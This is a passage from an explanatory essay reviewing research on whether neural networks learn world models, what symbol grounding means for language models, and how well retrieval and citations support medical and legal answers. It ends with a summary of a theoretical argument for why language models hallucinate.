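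*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and it had to learn from the data that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. It learned such relationships only roughly. A linear probe of its token representations accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

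Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors accumulated when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet sometimes fell into the sun or flew off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong positions. With a suitable amount of noise, the network predicted orbits better than the version that used tokens.

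But it still resembled Kepler more than Newton. When the network could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could use only the last two, the force became almost perfectly readable, with a probe accounting for 99.9 per cent of its variation, and the ellipse less so. Two positions are enough because, over a short interval Δt,

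r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the current motion in a straight line, so the only other thing the network has to compute is the acceleration.

This shows that a general-purpose network can learn to represent a Newtonian force without anyone building in the law. But the task was easier than the original because all of Liu and colleagues' planets orbited stars of the same mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass, which a network cannot infer from two positions. The evidence also comes only from probes, so it does not show that the network uses the force to predict the next position.

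The network with the longer memory also made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore does not favor Newton's model as long as the orbits are ordinary ellipses. A case such as a spacecraft firing its engine would require Newton's model.

### Models trained on ordinary text

Researchers have also found maps in large language models, which learn from text about many worlds at once. Liu and colleagues cite Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), which found that a map of the world appears when a language model's representations of places are projected onto a suitable plane. The paper also reports similar representations of dates.

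A readable map is fairly weak evidence, because word statistics already contain a rough geography and because a probe can succeed on an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues used a linear function to predict the latitude of intersections from their patterns. It accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the trained taxi network, but also for 53 per cent in an untrained one. Cities also stay where they are, whereas a system that gives medical advice has to keep track of things that change.

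Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave language models and people short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked where a particular object ended up. Earlier work had found that language models without extensive training on code failed at a similar task, but that task used formulaic lists of boxes and their contents. On the new stories, a model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people, who chose the right place 79.3 per cent of the time under a time limit. People became less accurate as the number of objects and movements grew, while two models with about 70 billion parameters were right almost every time, however many there were. Replacing the objects' names with invented words made little difference, so the models were not simply guessing where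 such things are usually kept.

The most complicated stories had only four objects and four places, far fewer than a long hospital record contains. The experiment also measured only answers, not internal activity, so it shows that the models can keep track of simple changes but not how they do it.

Results on logic puzzles are less favourable to older models. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study gave models clues about the seating arrangement of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements open, it usually accepted a further clue after one set and rejected the same clue after the other (its compression score was 0.21). GPT-4 could evidently reach the right answer without treating equivalent descriptions alike.

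*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of the gap between having a world model and using it. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the positions of a grid and gave language models a long sequence of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring positions. As the sequence grew, the models' representations of words at neighbouring positions moved closer together and came to mirror the grid. Four open-weight models could reliably supply a valid next word if they continued the sequence immediately. They did much worse when the sequence was part of a user's request and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, even though their representations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases.

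A second task required the models to apply a rule to the grid, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it. Even on the smaller of two grids, the open models were right only about 40 per cent of the time. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt included the coordinates of every word, so they mainly struggled to use a layout they had to infer. Lepori and colleagues call the inferred representations largely "inert".

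GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning first, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 was almost always right when the prompt gave the coordinates. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the scores are probably out of date, but supplying such information directly may still help. This suggests that a hospital should give a language model an explicit list of a patient's allergies and current drugs, instead of relying on it to assemble one from months of notes.

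Vafa and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in physics in a small test. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 time points and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other points were poor. All three had trained on text that explains gravity at length, so they presumably had the law available but did not recognise that it applied.

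### How far small worlds resemble medicine

The synthetic Othello network shows that predicting sequences can produce more than surface correlations, which some critics had denied. But a network can also predict extremely well without having understood its world, as the shortest-route taxi network shows, contrary to what some enthusiasts assumed. Although both experiments were small, their results concern the training method itself, so there is no reason to think they hold only for small networks.

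Results from the small networks suggest that how well a large language model represents patients depends heavily on its training data. In both Othello and Manhattan, networks learned the world well from random moves but poorly from skilled ones. Skilled choices cover few of the possible situations and seldom show what follows a bad decision. Medical records are more like skilled moves than random ones, because doctors try to choose well and rarely give a patient a drug they expect to do harm.

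Medical books, however, have an advantage over the Othello records because they state the rules outright. The Othello network was never given the rule that a move must trap a disc. A language model still has to apply the rules to a particular patient, and several of the models above had trouble with that step.

The effect of model size is less clear. Yuan and Søgaard found that larger models made fewer illegal moves in Othello, but the large taxi network lost track of its location more often than the narrow one. Large language models probably also store many features in overlapping patterns, so the same kind of interference could affect them. None of these experiments shows that this interference causes medical errors.

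Researchers could identify the taxi network's weakness because they had a complete map to compare it with. No equivalent exists for patients, but developers can still look for the same weakness by testing long and unusual cases, since ordinary ones would seldom reveal it.

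## What grounding means and whether text can supply it

The taxi network learned how its symbols relate to one another, but nothing in its training data indicated that they stood for streets in Manhattan. It would have learned the same relations if they had stood for tunnels in a mine. Critics of language models see a similar gap between the words that models produce and the things those words are about. Researchers use the term "grounding" for several connections that might close the gap, and only some of them affect high-stakes outcomes, such as whether a patient gets the right drug.

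### A dictionary in an unknown language

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner could recite every definition without knowing which word means "horse". Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to their shapes, were in the same position, and that any meaning in their output came from the people who read it.

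The regress ends if the learner already knows some of the words in another way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how large this starting vocabulary has to be. Harnad proposed that these words get their meaning from the senses, through the ability to tell things apart and sort them into categories. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he thought combining these words could produce the rest of the language. For instance, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

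In *Language writ large*, which includes an exchange with GPT-4, Harnad accepts that such a model can supply such descriptions, but the learner must already have grounded the words "horse" and "stripes". On this view, people can learn new words from a language model that has no grounded words of its own.

Medical students learn about liver enzymes indirectly, because no one can see or touch one at work. But unlike a language model, they had already learned words such as "pain" and "swallow" partly through experience. Harnad's argument is about what symbols mean, though, and does not by itself imply that a system without that experience will make any particular mistake.

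### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did predict mistakes. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself, imitating the other. It manages small talk, but then the castaway writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

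The argument behind the story has three premises. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on form never encounters what lies outside language. No system could work out the relation from form alone. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and that its use of language will eventually diverge from that of a speaker who has something to communicate.

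Only the prediction of divergence concerns behaviour, and Bender and Koller's examples of it are less convincing now. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible replies when asked how to build a coconut catapult, another question the octopus was supposed to be unable to answer. In their version of the story, the castaways might never notice the switch.

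In the emergency, the octopus also lacks both contact with this particular bear and knowledge of how bears behave and what people can do with sticks. The friend on the other island has no contact with the bear either, but has that knowledge and so could still give good advice. The octopus lacks it partly because it has seen only two people's messages, whereas a language model's training text includes survival manuals. If LeCun is right that text leaves out most everyday physical knowledge, the model would still fail in a strange enough emergency, but the reason would be that it lacked information about the world.

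The premise that the system learns only from form also no longer holds for most models in use. Many also train on images, and developers adjust them based on how people or checking programs score their answers.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about, as "Paris" is about a city. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement, so that "football" is associated with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Relational grounding connects it to other words, for example "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male". Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark. Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. For example, MYCIN, a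 medical program from the 1970s, searched a collection of facts and rules to diagnose blood infections and recommend treatment.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. If the word "horse" gets its meaning from a mental image, something still has to make the image about horses. Something also has to make a database entry about the thing it describes, and two speakers can agree on a meaning only if their words or thoughts already mean something.

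To separate reference from the senses, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings learns to predict what comes next in them. Its words would have rich links to sights, sounds and movements, but the network would have processed only recordings of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model processes their writing. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard that as a difference of degree.

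### How a model without senses could refer

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, philosophers largely agree that an internal state needs two things to be about something in the world. First, it must carry information that the system uses. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it represents fire only for a creature that uses it to detect fires. Second, the state needs a history of learning or selection that gives it a function, because without a function it could not represent the world wrongly. For example, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error.

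Language models arguably get information about the world through people, whose writing reflects their dealings with it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in this chain of testimony.

It is harder to show that a model has the right kind of function. Next-token prediction does not provide it, since success depends only on what comes next in the text. Their best candidate is preference tuning with human feedback, because the raters' standards usually include truthfulness. This training gives the model the function of making true statements, and its success depends on the state of the world. More tentatively, they suggest that worked examples in a prompt can provide such a function for a single task.

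On this account, having senses or a body doesn't guarantee that a system refers to anything. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, never learns to make true statements, so it probably doesn't refer to anything. SayCan uses a language model to plan for a robot that fetches things, but the robot's successes and failures don't change the model, so the body doesn't help the model refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

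The step about human feedback is the weakest. Raters reward answers they believe are true, and when they cannot check an answer, they may reward a confident falsehood. Training would then give the model the function of satisfying raters. The argument is most convincing for facts that raters can easily look up, and less convincing for treatment decisions, because raters seldom find out what happened to the patient.

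### Meaning from other words and other speakers

Some defenders of language models think that meaning does not require reference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning depends mainly on conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. For example, anyone who knows which inferences the word "and" permits knows what it means. Language models can learn much of this structure from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with the numerical codes that screens use for them. GPT-3 could then supply codes for other colour names, so its representations of the words roughly mirrored the relations between the colours.

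Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the argument for words like "and", but object that many networks of concepts are equally coherent. If someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout an anatomy textbook, the book would still be consistent with itself, but a surgeon who followed it could remove the wrong kidney. Something outside the network has to determine which version fits our world.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think a word's history connects it to what it refers to. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises their view that a model's input consists of words with a history of people using them to refer. People today can refer to Napoleon because a chain of speakers and writers connects them to those who knew him. By the same reasoning, the octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one, because it got the word from people who could. The word "coconut"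 would refer to nothing if waves happened to trace it in the sand.

Rhee accepts that reference can pass along such a chain, but thinks the chain leaves out how a model uses that reference, for instance to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee holds that any reference a model has is derivative and depends on patterns in human language that training converts into numerical relations. The question of use is close to testable, because a hospital can check, without settling what "refer" means, whether a model keeps two patients with the same surname apart.

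Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that meaning exists only within practices in which people make commitments, give reasons and answer for their mistakes, and so rejects looking for it inside the system. Fenoglio calls a world model "a representation without a practice" and concludes that making it richer brings it no closer to meaning. Defenders of LeCun's designs could reply that these systems, much like people, keep only the details that matter to the task. Fenoglio answers that the designers, not the system, decide the task and therefore which details matter.

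Even if that is right, it has little bearing on whether the system's answers are correct. Fenoglio concedes that richer representations may improve prediction and control, and holds that no evidence about a system's behaviour could show that it takes part in such a practice. Nurses rely on thermometers with good reason, though a thermometer doesn't take part in one. The argument is stronger as a point about responsibility, since it implies that someone must answer for acting on a model's advice, however capable the model becomes.

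### What models know about the senses

If sensory experience contributes something that text cannot, models trained on text should capture the sensory side of words least well. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). In earlier surveys, more than 4,000 people had rated words on features such as how pleasant something is, how easy it is to imagine, and how much people experience it by smell or with their legs. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, then compared the models' ratings with people's for about 4,400 words. When the models responded that they had no bodies, the researchers asked how strongly people experience each thing.

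Any two people disagree to some extent, so Xu and colleagues compared models against the level of agreement between individuals. They counted a model as matching people on a feature unless they found clear evidence that it agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Features | Matches across the four models |
|---|---|
| Seven not directly about the senses or movement | 16 of 28 |
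| Six about the senses | 4 of 24 |
| Five about movement | 2 of 20 |

All six matches on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. The image-trained models tended to have a larger advantage on features that people associate closely with vision. The strength of this association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 and 26 per cent in Gemini's over PaLM. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation with people's own ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. The models in each pair also differed in ways that the companies had not disclosed, so images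 may not explain the whole improvement.

More text might also narrow the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. Those ratings are numbers attached to words, so the models improved without new sensory experience.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, and the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.87. The researchers also asked models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words, and sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social life and verbal association. On this task no model exceeded 0.38, although two groups of people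 would agree at above 0.9. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They seem to have much of the relevant information but to use it as people do only when asked for it directly.

These studies measure how closely models resemble people, not whether they are correct. A model that associates "justice" more with courts than with anger hasn't made a mistake. The gap between what a model knows and what it volunteers could still matter in medicine, where Wu and colleagues found that most severe errors were omissions, but neither study tested whether that gap is related to the omissions.

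### May this patient take amoxicillin?

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether a patient can take amoxicillin for a chest infection. The patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, and amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the answer should normally be no. Each kind of grounding helps, but none guarantees the right answer.

| Grounding | What it provides | How the answer could still be wrong |
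|---|---|---|
| Referential | "Amoxicillin" is about that drug, and "the patient" about that person | The model makes a false statement about the right drug and the right person |
| Sensorimotor | A link between "rash" and what a rash looks like | The patient has no rash today, and the model overlooks the record |
| Relational | The fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin | The model has no information about the patient's allergy |
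| Communicative | A shared understanding of what the patient means by "allergic" | The patient misremembers which drug caused the reaction |
| Epistemic | Access to the patient's record and a drug reference | The record is out of date, or the model misreads it |

A system can refer successfully and still be dangerously wrong. If a model writes that a patient can safely take amoxicillin, the sentence can be false about her only if it refers to her. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that accuracy is irrelevant to whether a system refers. They give the example of prey animals, which often react to predators that are not there because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. A hospital would therefore learn very little about how often language models are right from proof that they refer.

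Past usage connects the word "amoxicillin" to the drug, but no past usage in the training text connects the model's words to a patient who arrived this morning. Those words are about her only because somebody opened her record. If that person opened the record of another patient with the same name, even a model with perfect knowledge of pharmacology would give advice about the wrong patient. Hospitals guard against this with identity numbers and wristbands, which work equally well whether or not the software understands anything.

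Relational and epistemic grounding do most to prevent the amoxicillin error, because the model has to connect amoxicillin with penicillin, and penicillin with this patient's record. A simple allergy-checking program makes the same two connections with a list of penicillins and access to the chart. By Harnad's standard, the program's symbols are as meaningless as those in the dictionary, so a system can answer this question reliably even if its symbols have no meaning of their own.

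Communicative grounding matters when the chart is misleading. A patient might report an allergy because penicillin once upset her stomach, while the doctor who records it thinks she means a life-threatening immune reaction. A model that takes the entry at face value could keep her from getting the best drug for a serious infection. Asking her what happened when she took penicillin would often settle the matter. A language model can ask that without a body, but it has to recognise that the word "allergy" is ambiguous.

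Sensorimotor grounding matters when someone has to recognise a physical sign, for example to decide whether a new rash is an allergic reaction. A text-only model would have to rely on a nurse's description, while a model that accepts images could examine a photograph. The results from Xu and colleagues give reason to expect text-only models to be weaker on sensory detail, but they do not show how often that weakness would change the prescription.

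## Tying answers to retrieved sources

In the amoxicillin example, the most useful connection was between the answer and a record. An answer has source grounding when identified documents or records support its claims. Developers usually try to do this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

Companies have made strong claims for the method. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes an executive at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters who said in 2024 that the method reduces hallucinations (plausible but false or unsupported statements) "to nearly zero" in one of the company's products. The maker of OpenEvidence, a medical tool that American doctors ask more than a million questions a day, promises "point-of-care answers grounded in the latest research", according to a review by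 Martyniuk and McNeil (2026).

### One question, from search to citation

Suppose a doctor asks for the safest dose of ibuprofen for a 74-year-old woman with a painful knee and failing kidneys. A good answer would probably be to use another painkiller, because ibuprofen can harm her kidneys further.

The preparation starts long before the question arrives. In the most common arrangement, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, developers split their documents into passages and have a network turn each passage into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software then does the same to the question and scores each passage, often by cosine similarity:

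similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

A passage with a high score is on a similar topic but may not be useful. The search might return a page about ibuprofen gel that mentions sore knees repeatedly and says nothing about tablets. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a search on whether poison ivy is contagious that returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. The model included some of this material in its answer.

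The software then selects a few of the passages, sometimes with a filter that removes irrelevant ones. If it keeps the dosing advice for healthy adults and drops the guideline on kidney disease, the model will receive accurate information about the wrong population.

The selected passages then go into the prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on them, and the model writes its answer. The passages change the model's token probabilities but don't force it to follow them. Even with a warning about kidneys in the prompt, it could recommend the usual dose, which appeared far more often in its training text.

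Finally, the model attaches citations, or a separate program adds them afterwards. In a case reported by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited used that dose to measure how the body handles the drug and did not examine which dose was safe.

### Agreement, truth and applicability

GPT-4o's ibuprofen answer did not agree with its source. An answer that does agree with its source can still be wrong if the source is false or out of date, or if it is true but does not apply to the case.

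A retrieved source can be outdated. When Magesh and colleagues asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it applied a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but the case described the old standard.

The ibuprofen leaflet for healthy adults may be correct and current, and the model may copy it exactly, but the woman with failing kidneys could still come to harm because the leaflet does not apply to her. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that read hospital records, therefore counts a claim as supported only if the cited evidence concerns the right patient, the right hospital visit and a consistent time. Whether an answer applies can also depend on the country. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and found that its answers fitted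 management guidelines better for searches from the United States. The study included only 80 evaluations, so this finding is suggestive at most.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that citations, as usually displayed, often show only whether a source exists. Checking that the source supports the claim takes more work, and judging whether it suits the patient takes medical knowledge.

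### How often citations support the claims

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer into statements and uses a language model to check each one against its cited sources. According to Stanford's AI institute (HAI), GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus on this task more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

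One study tested seven models on 800 medical questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. If these statements had been spread at random, only about 3 per cent of responses with ten statements would have been fully supported, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain responses.

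Newer models copy sources accurately but often quote too little. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions, giving them all the same sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the wording, and a language model judged whether the quotation alone supported the claim.

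| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

In most of Opus 5's failures, the quotation supported some details of the claim but not others. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1 per cent. Opus 5 had therefore mostly stayed within its sources, but a doctor could not have known that from its quotations alone.

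Results are worse for a product that the general public uses. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. Of the cited statements they could check, an estimated 57 per cent (give or take about 12 points) were supported by a cited page. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its cited pages gave.

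### Whether retrieval improves the answers

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The share of supported statements in an answer had practically no correlation with its accuracy and completeness (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews without citations scored 40.4 per cent on average, and those with citations scored 39.2 per cent.

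The automatic support checker disagreed with people on 19 statements in a sample of 100, and such errors tend to hide a modest correlation. The result would also make sense if Gemini answered mostly from what it learned in training and found pages to cite afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues raise this possibility, but testing it would have required running Gemini both with and without search.

Kim and colleagues made that comparison for other models. They used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and listed the facts an adequate answer to each must contain. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered every question with and without retrieval. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

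The search was the weakest step. Only 22 per cent of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31 per cent of questions none were. Together the passages contained 41 per cent of the necessary facts. GPT-4o then cited fewer than half of the relevant passages it received, and most of the retrieved passages it cited were irrelevant. With retrieval, 62 per cent of its answers were entirely factual, down from 68 per cent without it. It also left out necessary facts more often when the search had missed them, including some it had given without retrieval.

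To improve the search, the researchers had the model reason about the question before searching, and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages. They tested this version on nine models with new questions. It beat ordinary retrieval for all nine, but it didn't help the strongest models:

| Change in accuracy compared with no retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
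| Ordinary retrieval, exam-type questions | +2.1 points | −2.6 points |
| Improved retrieval, exam-type questions | +6.6 points | −1.0 point |
| Ordinary retrieval, published clinical cases | −0.3 points | −5.0 points |
| Improved retrieval, published clinical cases | +5.0 points | −1.0 point |

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what these tests cover, so the passages add little and can still mislead.

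Retrieval can work well when the documents match the questions. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* compares answers to 130 practical neurology questions with the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. GPT-4o was correct 60 per cent of the time on its own and 87 per cent when it could retrieve from a set of documents, and its wrong answers fell from 12 to 4 per cent. A different model that searched the web was correct 67 per cent of the time.

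A specialised product may also do better than a general model. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

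This is good evidence that specialists prefer OpenEvidence's answers, but weaker evidence that source grounding makes answers correct. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent the surveys. On questions from an independent collection, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points. Two-thirds of the doctors were assigned to see the answers without citations, and the median comparison took about two minutes, which leaves little time to check sources.

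### Tests of legal research tools

Lawyers, like doctors, need answers backed by an authority they can check. Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal tools that use retrieval (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They published the questions beforehand so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

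Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65 per cent of the questions and hallucinated on about 17 per cent. Westlaw was accurate on about 42 per cent and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62 per cent of questions, so only about half of its complete answers were accurate. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the direct answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

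The tools failed at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 per cent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's, often when it had found a relevant case. Westlaw sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided or attributed one party's argument to the judge, mistakes that a better search engine would not have corrected.

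These figures are a poor guide to the companies' current products. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) says that they appear to concern older versions, but it also cites *U.S. v. Farris*, an American appeals court decision from April 2026. The court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. This case shows that errors still reach courts, but a single brief can't establish how often. In an October 2025 benchmark by Vals AI, legal and general AI tools scored within about four points of each other and about seven points above lawyers, according to Vaquill, a company in the same market. Westlaw and Lexis declined to take part.

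### When looking things up is enough

A language model might not need an internal world model if documents supply the facts, because it would only have to find the right passage and restate it. This is plausible when an applicable document states the answer, as with many of the neurology questions. Some facts also have to be looked up because no internal model could contain them, such as details of a drug approved after training or the results of this morning's blood test. Kim and colleagues note that benchmarks like theirs seldom include such information, so their results probably understate how much retrieval can help in a hospital.

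Finding the right passage can itself require understanding the case. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a model's first guess was that a sick child had a parvovirus infection. Its search followed that guess and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection. Similarly, when Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. The tool had to identify the question as one about negligence before it could search for the right law.

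Sometimes no document describes the case. A list of 1,000 drugs contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, even without accounting for differences in age or kidney function. Suppose the woman with the painful knee also takes lithium for bipolar disorder and has been vomiting for two days. Separate documents would explain that ibuprofen, dehydration and kidney disease can each raise the amount of lithium in the blood, which is dangerous at high levels. But no document states what her lithium level will be a day after she takes ibuprofen.

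To answer, the system has to infer how the three effects combine in this patient, which requires at least a rough causal model of how the body removes lithium. That causal model could be inside the language model or in a separate program that calculates drug levels. Retrieval can supply the facts it needs, each with a citation, but no citation supports the resulting prediction. The system should therefore label the prediction as its own inference and recommend avoiding ibuprofen and measuring her lithium level promptly.

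## Why models state falsehoods, and what a world model would change

A system can label a prediction as its own inference only if it can distinguish knowledge from guesses, which language models often fail to do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

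Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that learning to predict text would lead models to state falsehoods even if every training document were true, and that the way developers grade models afterwards keeps these errors from disappearing.

### Producing true statements and recognising them

The first claim rests on the argument that producing only true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true. A system that produces only true statements must, in effect, have rejected all the false ones.

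To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a checker. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are false. The checker looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement and accepts the statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Half of the test statements come from the training text, and the other half are random picks from E. Then

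err ≥ 2 × err_check − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_check is the share of test statements that the checker gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

To see how the proof works, suppose the checker wrongly accepts a tenth of the false statements and wrongly rejects a tenth of the true text, so that err_check is 10 per cent. The model gives each false statement the checker accepts a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it must produce these statements more than a tenth of the time. If δ is zero, the model must also put a tenth of its probability on statements below the threshold, because a tenth of the training text falls there. True statements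 can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, which leaves nearly a tenth for false ones. In total, false statements make up nearly 20 per cent of the model's output, or more.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but real training text contains many, which should make errors more common. The theorem is useful only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is after the first stage of training. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce the training penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch.

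The proof covers any system that learns to match the distribution of a body of text, even one that has an excellent world model or doesn't write one token at a time. A world model can lower the floor only by making the system better at telling true statements from false ones.

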